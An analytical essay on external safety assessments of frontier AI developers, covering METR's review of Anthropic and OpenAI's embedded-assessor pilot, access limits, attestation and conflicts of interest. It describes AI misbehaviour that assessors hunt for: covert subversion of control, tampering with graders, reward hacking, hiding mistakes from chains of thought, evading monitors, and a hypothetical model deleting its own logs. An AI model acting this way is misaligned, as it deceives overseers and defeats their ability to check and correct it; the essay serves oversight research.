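METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Part of the evidence was an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. Anthropic's models had improved on this index 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The 95% confidence interval for that figure ran from 1.5 to 2.8, but other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4.

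According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change and found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

The scores of unreleased models make it much harder to argue that progress jumped once and otherwise continued at its old rate. Someone looking only at public models could still make that argument, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

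METR could also compare Anthropic's public statements with its private ones. In August the company had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version Anthropic called it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated a speedup factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

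Not all of this can be credited to employee-like access. METR began on 12 August, a month before Amodei's pledge and nine weeks before Anthropic announced the new arrangement, and finished on 29 October, so the new access seems to have covered the end of the project at most. METR called the project a "high-access assessment", and its terms were more limited than an employee's. Anthropic could decline individual requests, and METR worked from records and interviews. It neither requested nor received access to try the unreleased models itself.

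This somewhat supports OpenAI's approach, since a small team with less than employee-like access produced one of the year's most important outside findings. But METR had a well-defined question, and Anthropic already held most of the relevant data. The November report is therefore weak evidence about how much access a team would need to search for misbehaviour that nobody at the company has noticed.

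### Whether Anthropic's arrangement deserves the label

Most criticism of METR's November report was about what readers could see. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Brinsa notes that Anthropic kept control of the evidence, although METR controlled its own methods and conclusions. METR could state its main conclusions freely and mark where a redaction mattered, but it acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed that the redactions made the work harder to check.

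These limits are serious, but they are consistent with employee-like access, because employees normally cannot publish a company's secrets at all. Assessors need more freedom to publish than employees have. A company could give them every permission its researchers have, and they could still be able to tell the public very little.

A month before the new access began, Gyges (2026) went further, arguing in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check because it has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic, and has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to recuse itself under the rules that apply to accountants.

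The complaint about staffing is partly about scale, and six people are an improvement on two and a half. The complaint about authority holds for any voluntary scheme, including OpenAI's. The complaint about closeness is the most troubling, because embedding assessors in a company makes the problem worse. Assessors who share an office with the company's researchers for months will learn more from them, but will probably find it harder to embarrass them. Better access does not fix this problem, which requires rules about money and conflicts of interest, and preferably a second organisation looking at the same questions.

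Anthropic's arrangement seems to qualify as employee-like access to tools and systems, if METR's permissions are close to those of the risk-assessment team. Whether it works as a check on the company is less certain, and the first full assessment under the new terms will be better evidence of that than the November report.

### A checklist for judging an embedded assessment

The first seven questions test whether access is employee-like. The other three test whether the assessors are independent and whether the public can learn what they found. Altman's post did not cover publication, so a poor answer to question 9 would not breach his pledge. An answer still counts as "yes" if the only exceptions are of the kind listed in the table of sound reasons.

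1. Can assessors search the company's code, documents and training records for themselves? (Partly, if they can read only a set that the company selected.)
2. Can they read the internal messages in which staff discuss training, testing and incidents? (Partly, if they can see selected threads.)
3. Can they query the company's most capable internal models and earlier checkpoints, and read the chains of thought? (Partly, if they can use only some of these.)
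4. Can they design and run their own experiments, with enough compute to do it properly? (Partly, if the company must approve each one.)
5. Can they talk to any employee whose work is relevant, without clearance and without a minder? (Partly, if they can speak freely only to people on a list.)
6. Can they follow an unexpected lead beyond the question they came to answer? (Partly, if they can ask for a wider scope and the company decides.)
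7. Does their access continue without a fixed end? (Partly, if it ends on a set date but the company has committed to renewing it.)
8. Are the assessors free of company ownership, other significant business with the company, and payment that depends on their findings? (Partly, if this is true of some organisations but not others.)
9. Can they publish their conclusions without the company's consent, and tell readers where redactions affected them? (Partly, if whole subjects are off limits.)
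10. If the company refuses a request, can they appeal to somebody outside its management and make the refusal public? (Partly, if they can do only one of these.)

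## What each of the four assessors is given

All four agreements cover the same subject. In a passage of the announcement that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI writes that its first assessments focus on "alignment and safeguards for models during training and internal use", two periods that release testing mostly missed. OpenAI wants the assessments to complement its safety cases, which are written arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Outsiders can help by checking whether the evidence is sound.

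Each organisation has its own question, and OpenAI opens the models and records it thinks the question requires.

| | Apollo Research | METR | Goodfire | Transluce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Could models covertly subvert alignment or control, and would OpenAI notice? | What misaligned behaviour arose in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run? | What do a model's internal computations reveal about its training? | How well do OpenAI's alignment tests capture bad behaviour? |
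| People and time | Six people for four months | METR staff, in a first phase on one run | Interpretability researchers, publishing as they go | Staff approved by OpenAI, for six weeks from early December 2026 |
| Models | Selected public and unreleased models and checkpoints | Checkpoints from the run | Models in training | A handful, at least one of them internal only |
| Records | Training data, test results, records of interventions, monitoring systems and what they flagged | Rollouts from training and testing, monitoring records | Model internals | Selected alignment tests, past transcripts, raw chains of thought, safety cases |
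| Resources | Tools and compute from OpenAI | As agreed with OpenAI | Goodfire's own analysis platform | Compute, devices and workspace from OpenAI, but no payment |

OpenAI says an assessor may also receive source code and technical documentation, and talk with the company's researchers and engineers. That list describes the pilot as a whole, so an individual organisation may not get everything on it.

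### Apollo Research and the search for subversion

Apollo's team of six is large for this kind of work. If all six work full-time for four months, they will put in about 100 person-weeks, nearly four times what METR spent on its November report about Anthropic.

Apollo will assess subversion, which means a model covertly working against its developer's attempts to align or control it or its successors. It will test four claims in two stages, beginning with the claim that OpenAI's training did not encourage subversion. For the first stage, OpenAI promised selected models and checkpoints, relevant training data and test results, records of its interventions in training, its monitoring systems and the behaviour they flagged. It also promised access to researchers who can explain the context, and enough compute for Apollo to run its own tests.

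These materials are most useful together. Suppose the monitors flagged a model for hiding its mistakes, OpenAI changed the training, and the flags stopped. Apollo could use the intervention records to find the date of the change, then give the same tasks to checkpoints from before and after it. If the later model still hid its mistakes but no longer mentioned it in its chain of thought, the change would have made the problem harder to see without fixing it.

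Apollo Research has compared models at different stages of training before, in joint work with OpenAI. It found that as reinforcement learning went on, models could increasingly favour what their grader would reward over users' instructions or the stated preferences of OpenAI's leaders. The two organisations had also stress-tested OpenAI's training methods for preventing scheming. The pilot mainly adds OpenAI's own records of what it noticed and how it responded.

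That shared history should save Apollo weeks of learning how OpenAI's systems work. But Apollo may also have to judge training methods it has already studied with OpenAI, and it may find it awkward to conclude that those methods failed. This conflict of interest is milder than a financial one, but readers of Apollo's reports should know about it.

Apollo's access is also less certain than the length of the list suggests. OpenAI promised "selected" models and "relevant" data, and Apollo says its team works under "scoped rules of access". OpenAI could therefore withhold a checkpoint or dataset that bears directly on Apollo's question. Withholding an item for security reasons is easy to defend if it is, say, a powerful model without safeguards, but withholding one as irrelevant is much harder to defend because Apollo cannot judge the relevance of something it has not seen.

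Apollo and OpenAI disagree about how much access Apollo should get. In *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*, Faisal (2026) reports that Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, complained that OpenAI had interpreted the full scope as "one part of one model's training". Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called this a mischaracterisation of the initial access the company intended to give. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) adds that Apollo had already described the terms as falling short of what it thinks a credible assessment from inside a company requires. Talks were continuing in early December, so the table shows the access OpenAI announced for Apollo, which may be more than Apollo has received.

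### METR and the largest reinforcement learning run

METR gets a narrower range of material than the other assessors but has more freedom in using it. Its first assessment covers misaligned behaviour in a single reinforcement learning run, OpenAI's largest to date, including any failures that the company's own tests and monitors missed. METR can sample checkpoints from the run, rollouts from training and testing, and records of OpenAI's misalignment monitoring.

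Within the run, METR would set its own priorities. If it found something odder while searching the rollouts for one kind of misbehaviour, it could investigate that instead. It could also run elicitation experiments, which try to bring out behaviour that a model does not show by default. For example, if METR found a few rollouts in which the model had tampered with a grader, it could put an earlier checkpoint in the same situation many times to learn when the tampering began and how common it was.

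This comes closer than anything else in the pilot to a safety researcher's freedom to follow a lead, but it is limited to one run. If a rollout suggested that the model had learned a trick from another team's experiment, METR would need OpenAI's agreement to examine that experiment. The problems that led to the Hugging Face incident began in runs for several research models, so an assessor confined to one run might have seen only some of them.

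Choosing the largest run is still sensible. A company that could pick any run might offer an unusually clean one, and committing to the largest leaves it much less room to do that. A long, expensive run also gives a model many chances to learn to cheat, and it is more likely than a small experiment to produce something that OpenAI will use widely. But small experiments may be less carefully supervised, and METR's first phase would not cover them.

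The monitoring records may also have gaps. METR and Redwood Research tested OpenAI's monitoring, and METR reported in October that the company was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs when the testing began. OpenAI now monitors all such runs of its most capable models. If the largest run started before that change, its early monitoring records could be thin. METR would then have to rely on the rollouts themselves for that part of the run, and could check OpenAI's monitors only for the later part.

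OpenAI described this tentatively, writing that it and METR "intend" to conduct the work and that METR "would" set the priorities, subject to agreed access, resources and safety arrangements. METR could therefore have less freedom in practice, for instance if its compute budget allowed only a few elicitation experiments. OpenAI and METR have also provisionally agreed on a second assessment, which would examine the company's monitoring.

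### Goodfire and the question of contract work

Goodfire's researchers will study what happens inside OpenAI's models. A language model converts text into long lists of numbers and transforms them in many steps to produce each word. Interpretability researchers record those numbers and look for patterns that go with something recognisable, such as the model treating its situation as a test. They can sometimes then watch for such a pattern in later checkpoints, even if the chain of thought shows no sign of it. The other three organisations work mainly from what models write and do, so Goodfire could catch something they all miss.

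But OpenAI describes Goodfire's purpose differently from the others'. The main objective is "training run monitoring, debugging, and alignment", and the primary audience is OpenAI's own researchers, who will use the findings to make safety improvements. Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns during the collaboration. Mowshowitz writes that this "seems a lot like Goodfire doing contract work for OpenAI", although he is glad that OpenAI is getting the help.

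Assessment and debugging differ in what counts as success. An assessment succeeds if it reaches a sound judgement about the company, even one the company dislikes, while debugging succeeds if the model gets better. This is a better way to tell them apart than checking for a contract, because conventional assessors have contracts too. In sample terms that OpenAI published in 2025, the outside organisation is the "Supplier" and its testing comes under "Services".

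Suppose Goodfire found a pattern linked to deception halfway through a training run. As a debugger, it would help OpenAI remove the pattern and move on, but as an assessor it would also want to report how long the pattern had been there, whether OpenAI's staff had noticed it, and whether the fix lasted. The same people can do both jobs, but they would then have an interest in judging their own fix a success.

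As OpenAI describes it, Goodfire's role is closer to contract work than to assessment. The work may still make OpenAI's models safer, possibly more directly than any report would. But it adds little to the outside scrutiny Altman promised, so the pilot probably has three independent assessors rather than four.

The question is more pressing because OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Mowshowitz relays this from The Information, a technology news outlet. Goodfire reportedly turned OpenAI down because it thought it could be more valuable without the sale. This is a press account of private talks, and nothing in it suggests that OpenAI owns any part of Goodfire.

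If the report is accurate, Goodfire evidently values its independence enough to turn down a sum like that. But OpenAI or one of its rivals might bid again, and Goodfire's shareholders would then benefit from its having a record of pleasing its most prominent clients. The AI Evaluator Forum's letter in September objected to assessors that a company owns or does other significant business with. A rejected offer is neither of these, but a conflict disclosure ought to include it.

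### Transluce and OpenAI's own tests

Transluce will mainly examine the internal evaluations that OpenAI runs after post-training, the stages that follow pretraining, to detect problems such as deception, manipulation and reward hacking. It will review what those tests cover and use the models to find out how well the evaluations work. This matters well beyond the six-week project, because a weak test can make a bad model look safe, and OpenAI's staff rely on such tests when they decide whether a model is fit to use.

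Transluce's staff will have access to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. They can read the models' raw chains of thought, selected evaluations, safety case documents and a large number of transcripts from earlier training and testing. Transluce may also use some of its own tools and tests on the models.

Transluce could, for example, use all this to look for deception in transcripts that an OpenAI test had passed as honest. If it found any, it could check whether the same model deceived people in tests that Transluce designed. A large gap between the two results would suggest that OpenAI's test was measuring the wrong thing, or that the model had recognised it as a test.

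Transluce sees only selected evaluations, which is the weak point. If OpenAI left out its poorest ones, Transluce could describe the rest accurately and still give readers too good an impression of the whole set. The transcripts offer some protection, since they may show kinds of misbehaviour that none of the selected tests was built to find. Transluce could then ask whether OpenAI has a test for them.

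Transluce and its staff are taking no payment from OpenAI, which covers the cost of compute and supplies devices and a temporary workspace. The lack of payment removes the most obvious financial pressure, but Transluce still depends on OpenAI for the means to do the work, as any assessor of an unreleased model must.

Transluce's pilot starts in early December 2026 and lasts six weeks, so it should end around mid-January. Transluce and OpenAI then intend to do "a more complete assessment" of the alignment evaluations in early 2027, with broader and deeper access, but they have not settled the details. Some reports confuse the two projects and give 2027 as the start of Transluce's assessment.

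The pilot lasts only six weeks, including Christmas and the New Year. Transluce realistically calls it a first step. The planned follow-up is better evidence of OpenAI's intentions than the spokesperson's remark about deepening relationships, because it has a subject, an approximate date and a direction. But it is only an agreed intention, and even access broader than a handful of models and some selected tests could fall far short of an employee's.

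### Working on site and getting staff approved

The protocols in OpenAI's announcement provide for "a secure, on-site environment", where assessors can use unreleased models without OpenAI having to send out copies.

A company that supplies the computers can usually see which files people open and what they search for, so OpenAI may be able to work out where an inquiry is heading before the assessors are ready to discuss it. Employees work under the same conditions, and some logging is reasonable given the access to unreleased models. It would be less reasonable for the people under assessment to see the logs, and a company could easily have a security team with no part in the assessment review them instead.

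Under Transluce's terms, each member of the embedded staff needs OpenAI's approval before the pilot begins, and OpenAI can screen them for problems with security, confidentiality or conflicts of interest. Those are ordinary grounds, and a company would be careless to let somebody handle its source code without checks.

OpenAI could use its power of approval to keep out people it finds awkward. AI safety is a small field, and many of the best-qualified assessors have worked for a frontier company, have friends at one, or have criticised one in public, so OpenAI could probably find a plausible conflict of interest for almost anybody. There is no evidence that it has done so. The best safeguard would be for the assessors to publish how many people OpenAI turned down and on which grounds, without naming them. Transluce has promised to be open about requests for access that OpenAI refuses, but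 has made no similar promise about staff it rejects.

### Conflicts of interest, cool-off periods and pay

OpenAI's protocols also cover conflict disclosures and cool-off periods. A cool-off period is the time someone must wait before moving to a role that might conflict with their previous one. Regulators and auditors have long used such rules for staff who want to join, or have just left, a company they examine.

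These reasons apply strongly to AI. An assessor who hopes to work at OpenAI next year has a motive to be lenient now, and frontier companies pay far more than nonprofits can. An assessor who moved to a competitor would know OpenAI's training methods in detail. A former OpenAI employee who became an assessor might have to judge her own work or a close colleague's.

Strict rules would also deprive the assessors of expertise. Recent former employees know best where to look inside OpenAI, and a long cool-off period would keep them away until their knowledge was out of date. Disclosure is often the better remedy for a small conflict, because readers can then decide how much it matters. It works less well for a large one, since declaring a big financial interest in the outcome doesn't remove it.

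In 2025, before the pilot, OpenAI wrote that it offers all its outside assessors compensation, either as direct payment or as free or subsidised use of its models, and that some decline. It also wrote that payment never depends on the results, which is one of the conditions in the AI Evaluator Forum's letter. This rule prevents the most direct kind of pressure, but an assessor whose budget depends on OpenAI will still want to be invited back. Transluce avoids that problem by taking no fee, but if all assessors worked unpaid, they would depend on donors and the system would probably stay small.

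### How an assessor asks for more access

Under OpenAI's protocols, the scope can change as the work goes on. Transluce gives the clearest account of how. Its staff can ask for more access at any point, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. If they disagree, Transluce can escalate from its contact at OpenAI to the company's executives, and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. In its final report, Transluce will list what it requested and what OpenAI approved or declined, and explain how this affected its conclusions.

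Publishing the requests gives OpenAI a reason to grant more of them. A long list of refusals would embarrass the company, especially if the assessor explained which conclusions the refusals kept it from reaching. OpenAI would also have to think about its reasons for each refusal, since it might have to defend them before a board committee.

One practical weakness of the procedure is the time it can take. If Transluce asked for another set of transcripts in its second week and OpenAI took two weeks to agree, at least half of the six-week project would be over before anyone could read them. An appeal to a board committee could easily take longer than the whole project. Apollo has four months, so it can wait longer, but its disagreement with OpenAI over the basic scope shows how much of that time an argument can take up.

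The other weakness is that assessors can request only what they know about or can guess. A safety researcher at OpenAI might come across a worrying experiment while searching for something else, but an outsider with a fixed set of files would never learn that it existed, so it would not appear in the list of refused requests. Assessors could therefore have quite limited access even if a report showed that every request was granted.

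### OpenAI's case that the access is deep

Lama Ahmad, quoted by NPR, defended the pilot by saying it gives "deep access" to some of OpenAI's most sensitive tools and models, chosen for their importance to safety claims. She has a strong case that they are sensitive, since OpenAI is offering checkpoints from its largest reinforcement learning run, a model it uses only internally, and the records of what its monitors caught.

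Earlier assessors lacked some of this. After testing GPT-5.6 Sol, METR worried that a drop in cheating might only mean the model had become better at evading detection. Checkpoints and rollouts from throughout a training run give assessors a real chance of telling the difference. They can see whether cheating became rarer after a particular change, whether the model's reasoning became vaguer at the same time, and whether the cheating returns in situations that training did not cover.

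OpenAI can also reasonably argue that a focused team will get more done. An assessor with access to everything in the company might spend the first month finding out where things are. Six weeks with selected transcripts may well be more productive than six weeks with a general search tool, provided that OpenAI has selected the right ones.

Ahmad's argument is weakest on that condition. She describes how deep the access goes, but the complaint about the pilot is mostly about how broad the access is and who decides. A company can show an outsider its most secret model and still withhold the messages in which staff discuss what the model did last week. An assessor should also be able to question the company's view of which claims are important, because the company can misjudge what matters, as it did with the agents' messages before the Hugging Face incident.

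The assignments also cover much the same part of OpenAI's work. Apollo, METR and Transluce will all look at how models behave in training or in tests, and Goodfire will study the computations behind that behaviour. Some overlap is useful, since two teams may notice different things in similar material. But GovAI recommended that embedded assessors should, at a minimum, also examine the permissions and security controls that apply to a company's internal agents, and none of the four assignments focuses mainly on these. OpenAI also has not asked any of the assessors to concentrate on how its staff handle warnings, although Apollo may learn something about that from the intervention records and more from the employees it is allowed to question.

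## Whom the assessors may talk to, and what that does to an audit

Apollo may learn from intervention records that OpenAI changed a training run on a certain day, but it will usually have to ask someone why. OpenAI clears certain employees in advance, known as approved contacts, to discuss the assessment, and conditions apply to conversations with anyone else.

### The rules on conversation

OpenAI agreed that Apollo Research could publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, a right Apollo calls essential to the pilot. NPR reported Apollo's rules on who can talk to whom, and Mowshowitz quotes Apollo's summary of what it can publish afterwards.

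| Situation | What Apollo's assessors can do |
|---|---|
| They have a question for an approved contact | Ask it directly |
| They want to question another employee | Ask OpenAI for permission |
| An employee who is not an approved contact approaches them | Bring OpenAI in before any substantive conversation |
| They want to publish something they learned in conversation | Get a formal statement from OpenAI confirming it, or establish it independently |
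| OpenAI declines to confirm it | Report the refusal and explain how it limits their conclusions |

When an unapproved employee approaches, the assessor has to involve OpenAI before going further. The conversation can resume once OpenAI knows about it, so this is less drastic than a duty to end it for good, but in the moment the two may not differ much. If an engineer stops an assessor in a corridor and starts describing a problem, the assessor has to interrupt her before she reaches the substance, and she may not come back.

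Much depends on what OpenAI does once it knows about a conversation. NPR did not report whether the company can forbid it, send somebody to sit in on it, or require the employee's name. All three would bother an engineer who thinks her manager has hidden something, though probably not one who is clarifying a technical point.

Sometimes an employee will reveal confidential information before the assessor can stop her. Apollo's publication rule covers information "based on employee discussions", with no exception for unsolicited remarks. So the assessor can't publish the remark on the employee's word alone, but can look for evidence of it in the records.

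OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to employees it hasn't already approved. But each request reveals something about what the assessors are investigating. If Apollo asks for the one engineer who maintains a particular grader, people at OpenAI can guess what Apollo has noticed.

### Which assessors can question staff, and who can read Slack

Sydney Von Arx of Nightingale told NPR that "only two" of the assessors "seem to really be allowed to talk to employees". NPR did not name the two, but Apollo is clearly one of them, since OpenAI promised it access to "researchers who can provide context".

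The other is probably Goodfire, whose work is meant for OpenAI's own researchers and would make little sense if it couldn't talk to them. The access OpenAI listed for METR consists of checkpoints, rollouts and monitoring records. Transluce has a point of contact at OpenAI for disagreements, but its published terms don't mention interviews. Goodfire's role is closer to contract work, so if this reading is correct, only one of the three groups doing independent assessment can question staff.

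METR and Transluce may still get to talk to some staff. In its announcement, OpenAI lists "discussions with the researchers and engineers responsible for the work" among the resources it gives assessors according to need. Both groups clearly need these discussions. If METR found a week with no monitoring records, it would want to ask whether the monitors were off or somebody had lost the files. Transluce is judging OpenAI's alignment tests, and the people who wrote a test usually know which cases they left out and why.

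Von Arx also said that "nobody has access to internal Slack", the messaging system where OpenAI's staff discuss their work. NPR printed no reply from OpenAI on this point. The published lists of what Apollo, METR and Transluce can see do not include staff messages.

Messages and interviews are useful for different reasons. An engineer who explains a decision in December knows how it turned out, and may sincerely remember having more doubts than she had. Her messages from June record what she thought at the time. But messages are full of jokes, abbreviations and references to meetings, and an outsider who has no one to ask about them could easily mistake a joke for an admission of wrongdoing.

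OpenAI could argue that staff would write less candidly if they knew assessors were reading, which would hurt its own safety work as well as the assessment. This is a better objection than secrecy, and it applies to any system in which outsiders read live conversations. It doesn't apply to past conversations, which staff can no longer word more carefully, so OpenAI could open the work channels on training and testing up to 16 November, the day it announced the pilot.

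### How attestation works

An attestation is a formal statement by OpenAI confirming something an assessor learned in conversation, so that the assessor can publish it. For Apollo the process works roughly like this:

1. An employee tells an assessor something that bears on the assessment.
2. The assessor looks for evidence of it in the models and records. If Apollo can establish the finding independently, it doesn't need an attestation.
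3. Otherwise, Apollo asks OpenAI to attest to the information.
4. If OpenAI does so, Apollo can publish it. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

This procedure has decent arguments in its favor. Employees are sometimes wrong, or know only how their own team works, so an assessor who published everything they said would sometimes publish errors. A formal statement also lets an assessor publish a fact without identifying the engineer who mentioned it.

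An attestation both confirms that the information is true and gives Apollo permission to publish it. So when OpenAI declines to give one, readers can't tell whether the information was false, true but commercially sensitive, or true but embarrassing. Apollo wrote that OpenAI cannot request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable, but it mentioned no similar limit on declining an attestation.

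OpenAI could fix most of this by giving a reason with each refusal. "We believe this is wrong" and "we can't discuss this publicly" would give readers very different impressions, and neither would reveal a secret.

### A hypothetical case of missing failures

The following case is invented. OpenAI gives Apollo a test report on an internal model, listing 10 instances of misbehaviour in 2,000 rollouts, a rate of 0.5%. In 50 of the remaining rollouts, the model deleted its own logs after finishing the task. The team that ran the test blamed a software fault and left those rollouts out of the count. If the deletions were misbehaviour, the rate is 60 in 2,000, or 3%.

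An engineer who is not an approved contact thinks the team got this wrong. She mentions to an Apollo assessor that the report leaves out the log deletions. The assessor stops her and involves OpenAI.

OpenAI might attest to what she said. If it confirms that the team excluded 50 rollouts and explains why, Apollo can publish both rates and argue for whichever it finds more plausible. But OpenAI could also truthfully attest only that the team excluded some rollouts for technical reasons, and readers would learn almost nothing from that.

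Apollo might be able to check this without relying on OpenAI's word. If it can read the original rollouts, it can count the deletions itself; otherwise, it can give the model the same tasks and see whether it deletes its logs again. Either would be stronger evidence than the engineer's remark in a corridor. But a new test could not show that OpenAI's staff had seen the deletions and left them out, which is the more troubling part of what the engineer said.

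Now suppose the original rollouts are outside Apollo's scope, the new test is inconclusive, and OpenAI declines to attest. Apollo can report the refusal but can't publish the engineer's account. It might write that it could not confirm that the test report was complete. A careful reader would trust the 0.5% figure less but wouldn't know whether the right number was 0.6% or 3%.

Apollo would also have to be willing to annoy OpenAI. When Apollo's head of research complained in public about the scope of the pilot, OpenAI's Mark Chen said the company was "disappointed at this attempt to influence decision making", according to Faisal. It is a good sign that Apollo complained. But an assessor with months left to work at a company can't complain in public every week, and might respond to a refusal about 50 rollouts with only a sentence in an appendix.

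In the last version, the engineer never speaks. She knows that the assessor would have to involve OpenAI, and she doesn't want her manager to learn that she went to an outsider about a colleague's report. Apollo therefore has nothing to look for and no attestation to request. It reports the rate as 0.5%, and nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the test report was complete.

### Von Arx's objection and OpenAI's reply

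Von Arx's main argument for interviews is that employees "help you find your blind spots". OpenAI chooses the approved contacts to suit the agreed question, so they are the people most likely to know about the problems everyone expected. But someone who came across an unexpected problem could be on any team.

OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask for more contacts and that there is a process for getting statements about things they have learned informally.

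The offer of more contacts is valuable because people in large organisations often refer each other to colleagues. If an approved contact says that a colleague built the grader and knows its quirks, Apollo can ask to speak to that colleague, who may name another. A patient assessor could reach many people outside the original list this way, if OpenAI usually agrees to its requests and answers them quickly. Apollo could help readers judge this by publishing how many contacts it requested and how long OpenAI took to answer.

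The process for informal information helps only after an assessor has heard something. Von Arx's objection still stands for the engineer in the hypothetical case who keeps quiet. Neither answer helps there, because Apollo doesn't know she exists and can't ask for her by name.

She also made a simpler point about the word "employee", asking people to imagine being one who could discuss company information only with "whitelisted coworkers" and had no Slack. Her point seems right. Question 5 of the checklist for judging an embedded assessment is whether assessors can talk to any relevant employee without clearance, and under Apollo's terms the answer is "partly". Question 2 is about reading internal messages, and for the pilot the answer is "no".

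### Whether a lighter rule would do

Requiring approval in advance protects secrets that have nothing to do with the assessment. An engineer talking freely might mention a new chip or an unannounced product to an assessor who also works with OpenAI's competitors. The rule also spares busy people from interruptions and keeps assessors from mistaking a junior employee's guess for the company's position.

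Other rules already provide much of this protection. Apollo can't publish a remark without an attestation or independent evidence, so a wrong guess is unlikely to reach the public as a finding. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information. Employees who are busy can say so. The remaining danger is that assessors learn too much, and an approved contact can accidentally reveal something about as easily as anyone else.

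A lighter rule would let any employee talk to an assessor about models, tests and incidents relevant to the assessment. OpenAI would list the subjects that were off limits and could name a few especially sensitive projects whose staff would still need clearance. Assessors would log each conversation, and the log would go to the Safety and Security Committee instead of the employee's managers.

OpenAI could reply, correctly, that approval can prevent a leak, whereas a log only helps to trace one. This justifies strict treatment of the most sensitive projects, but it is much less convincing for the rest of the company. Under the lighter rule, OpenAI would mainly lose the ability to find out about a conversation before it happens, and that advance knowledge is what would deter an employee with bad news from speaking.

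### What a financial auditor can ask

Under British company law, by contrast, an auditor can require any officer or employee of a company to provide whatever information or explanations the auditor thinks necessary (Companies Act 2006, section 499). The company doesn't draw up a list of approved contacts. The Act exempts information covered by legal professional privilege, which broadly protects confidential dealings with lawyers.

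Under section 501, anyone who knowingly or recklessly gives the auditor a materially misleading answer commits an offence. So does anyone who fails to answer without delay, unless a prompt answer wasn't reasonably practicable.

As Parliament passed it, the Act also covered information that nobody thinks to ask for. Section 418 required the directors' report to state that, as far as each director was aware, the auditor was not missing any relevant information, and that each director had taken the steps they ought to have taken to find out. OpenAI's executives could voluntarily sign a similar statement at the end of each assessment. In the hypothetical case, the team leader who left out the log deletions would then have to disclose them or let the executives sign a false statement.

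Auditors also use a procedure that resembles attestation. International Standard on Auditing 580 requires them to obtain written representations from management, though these are not sufficient evidence on their own. If managers refuse to provide one, the auditor has to consider what the refusal implies about their honesty and the rest of the evidence. If they refuse one of the most basic representations, such as that they have given the auditor all relevant information, the auditor cannot give an opinion on the accounts. Apollo's right to publish a refusal is a weaker version of this, because OpenAI doesn't need a favourable opinion from Apollo to stay in business.

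The comparison is slightly unfair to OpenAI. Financial auditors have statutory powers because they also have statutory duties, and an auditor who leaks a client's secrets can lose the right to practise. Nobody licenses AI assessors, so a company has more reason to be careful about what they hear. But the large accountancy firms audit companies that compete with each other, which suggests that professional rules can protect trade secrets without a list of people the auditor is allowed to meet.

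### The dismissal of Korbak, Wang and Balesni

OpenAI employees deciding whether to approach an assessor will think about what might happen to them afterwards. They may think of Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, three safety researchers whom the company dismissed about six weeks before it announced the pilot.

CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, published on 1 October 2026, gives OpenAI's stated reason for the departures. A spokesperson said an investigation had confirmed that the three "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", violating company policies and breaking trust. That sentence did not identify the information or anyone who received it. The company also alleged a pattern of misconduct. *OpenAI fires three employees who allegedly shared info* (Washenko, 2026) reported the allegation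 that the information had gone to an external AI safety group.

The three gave their own account about a week later, in a letter to the Safety and Security Committee and two other OpenAI bodies responsible for safety. Korbak and colleagues wrote that they never believed they had engaged with outsiders beyond the mandates of their jobs.

According to the letter, nothing like the Hugging Face investigation had happened before, and OpenAI was still developing its policies for it during the work. The letter also says that Korbak, as METR's technical contact, made every effort to follow those policies as they stood at the time.

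Balesni, a founding member of Apollo Research before he joined OpenAI, had been working on an agreement between AI companies to keep models' reasoning readable by monitors. According to the letter, he coordinated this work with board members and senior executives. He checked in with his managers and removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them.

By their account, Wang's case had nothing to do with outside groups. She had access to an executive's email for recruiting, and asked OpenAI's IT staff to remove that access when she no longer needed it. The staff did not, and she could not remove it herself. When she accidentally opened a sensitive message, she told the executive within minutes.

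OpenAI made its public allegation against all three researchers together, so it is unclear which of these events it was attributing to whom. The table separates what each researcher acknowledges from what is disputed or unknown.

| | What the researcher acknowledges | What remains in dispute or unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | Close communication with METR during the investigation | Whether he shared anything that the policies of the time ruled out |
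| Wang | Opening a sensitive email meant for an executive | Whether OpenAI accepts that it was an accident, and whether it was the reason for her dismissal |
| Balesni | Sharing edited materials with people outside OpenAI | Whether the materials were still sensitive, and whether senior staff had approved |

The three also denied leaking a story to The Information about new model designs that would be harder to monitor, and said they did not know who had. They mentioned rumours that they had shared a memo written for the board, and said OpenAI had never raised this with them.

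*The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026) quotes Balesni as saying OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". If that is accurate, it bears directly on the pilot, because how much he talked to these organizations counted against him, as well as what he disclosed. But this is one side's memory of a conversation, reported in an opinion piece by Koch, who helps AI whistleblowers.

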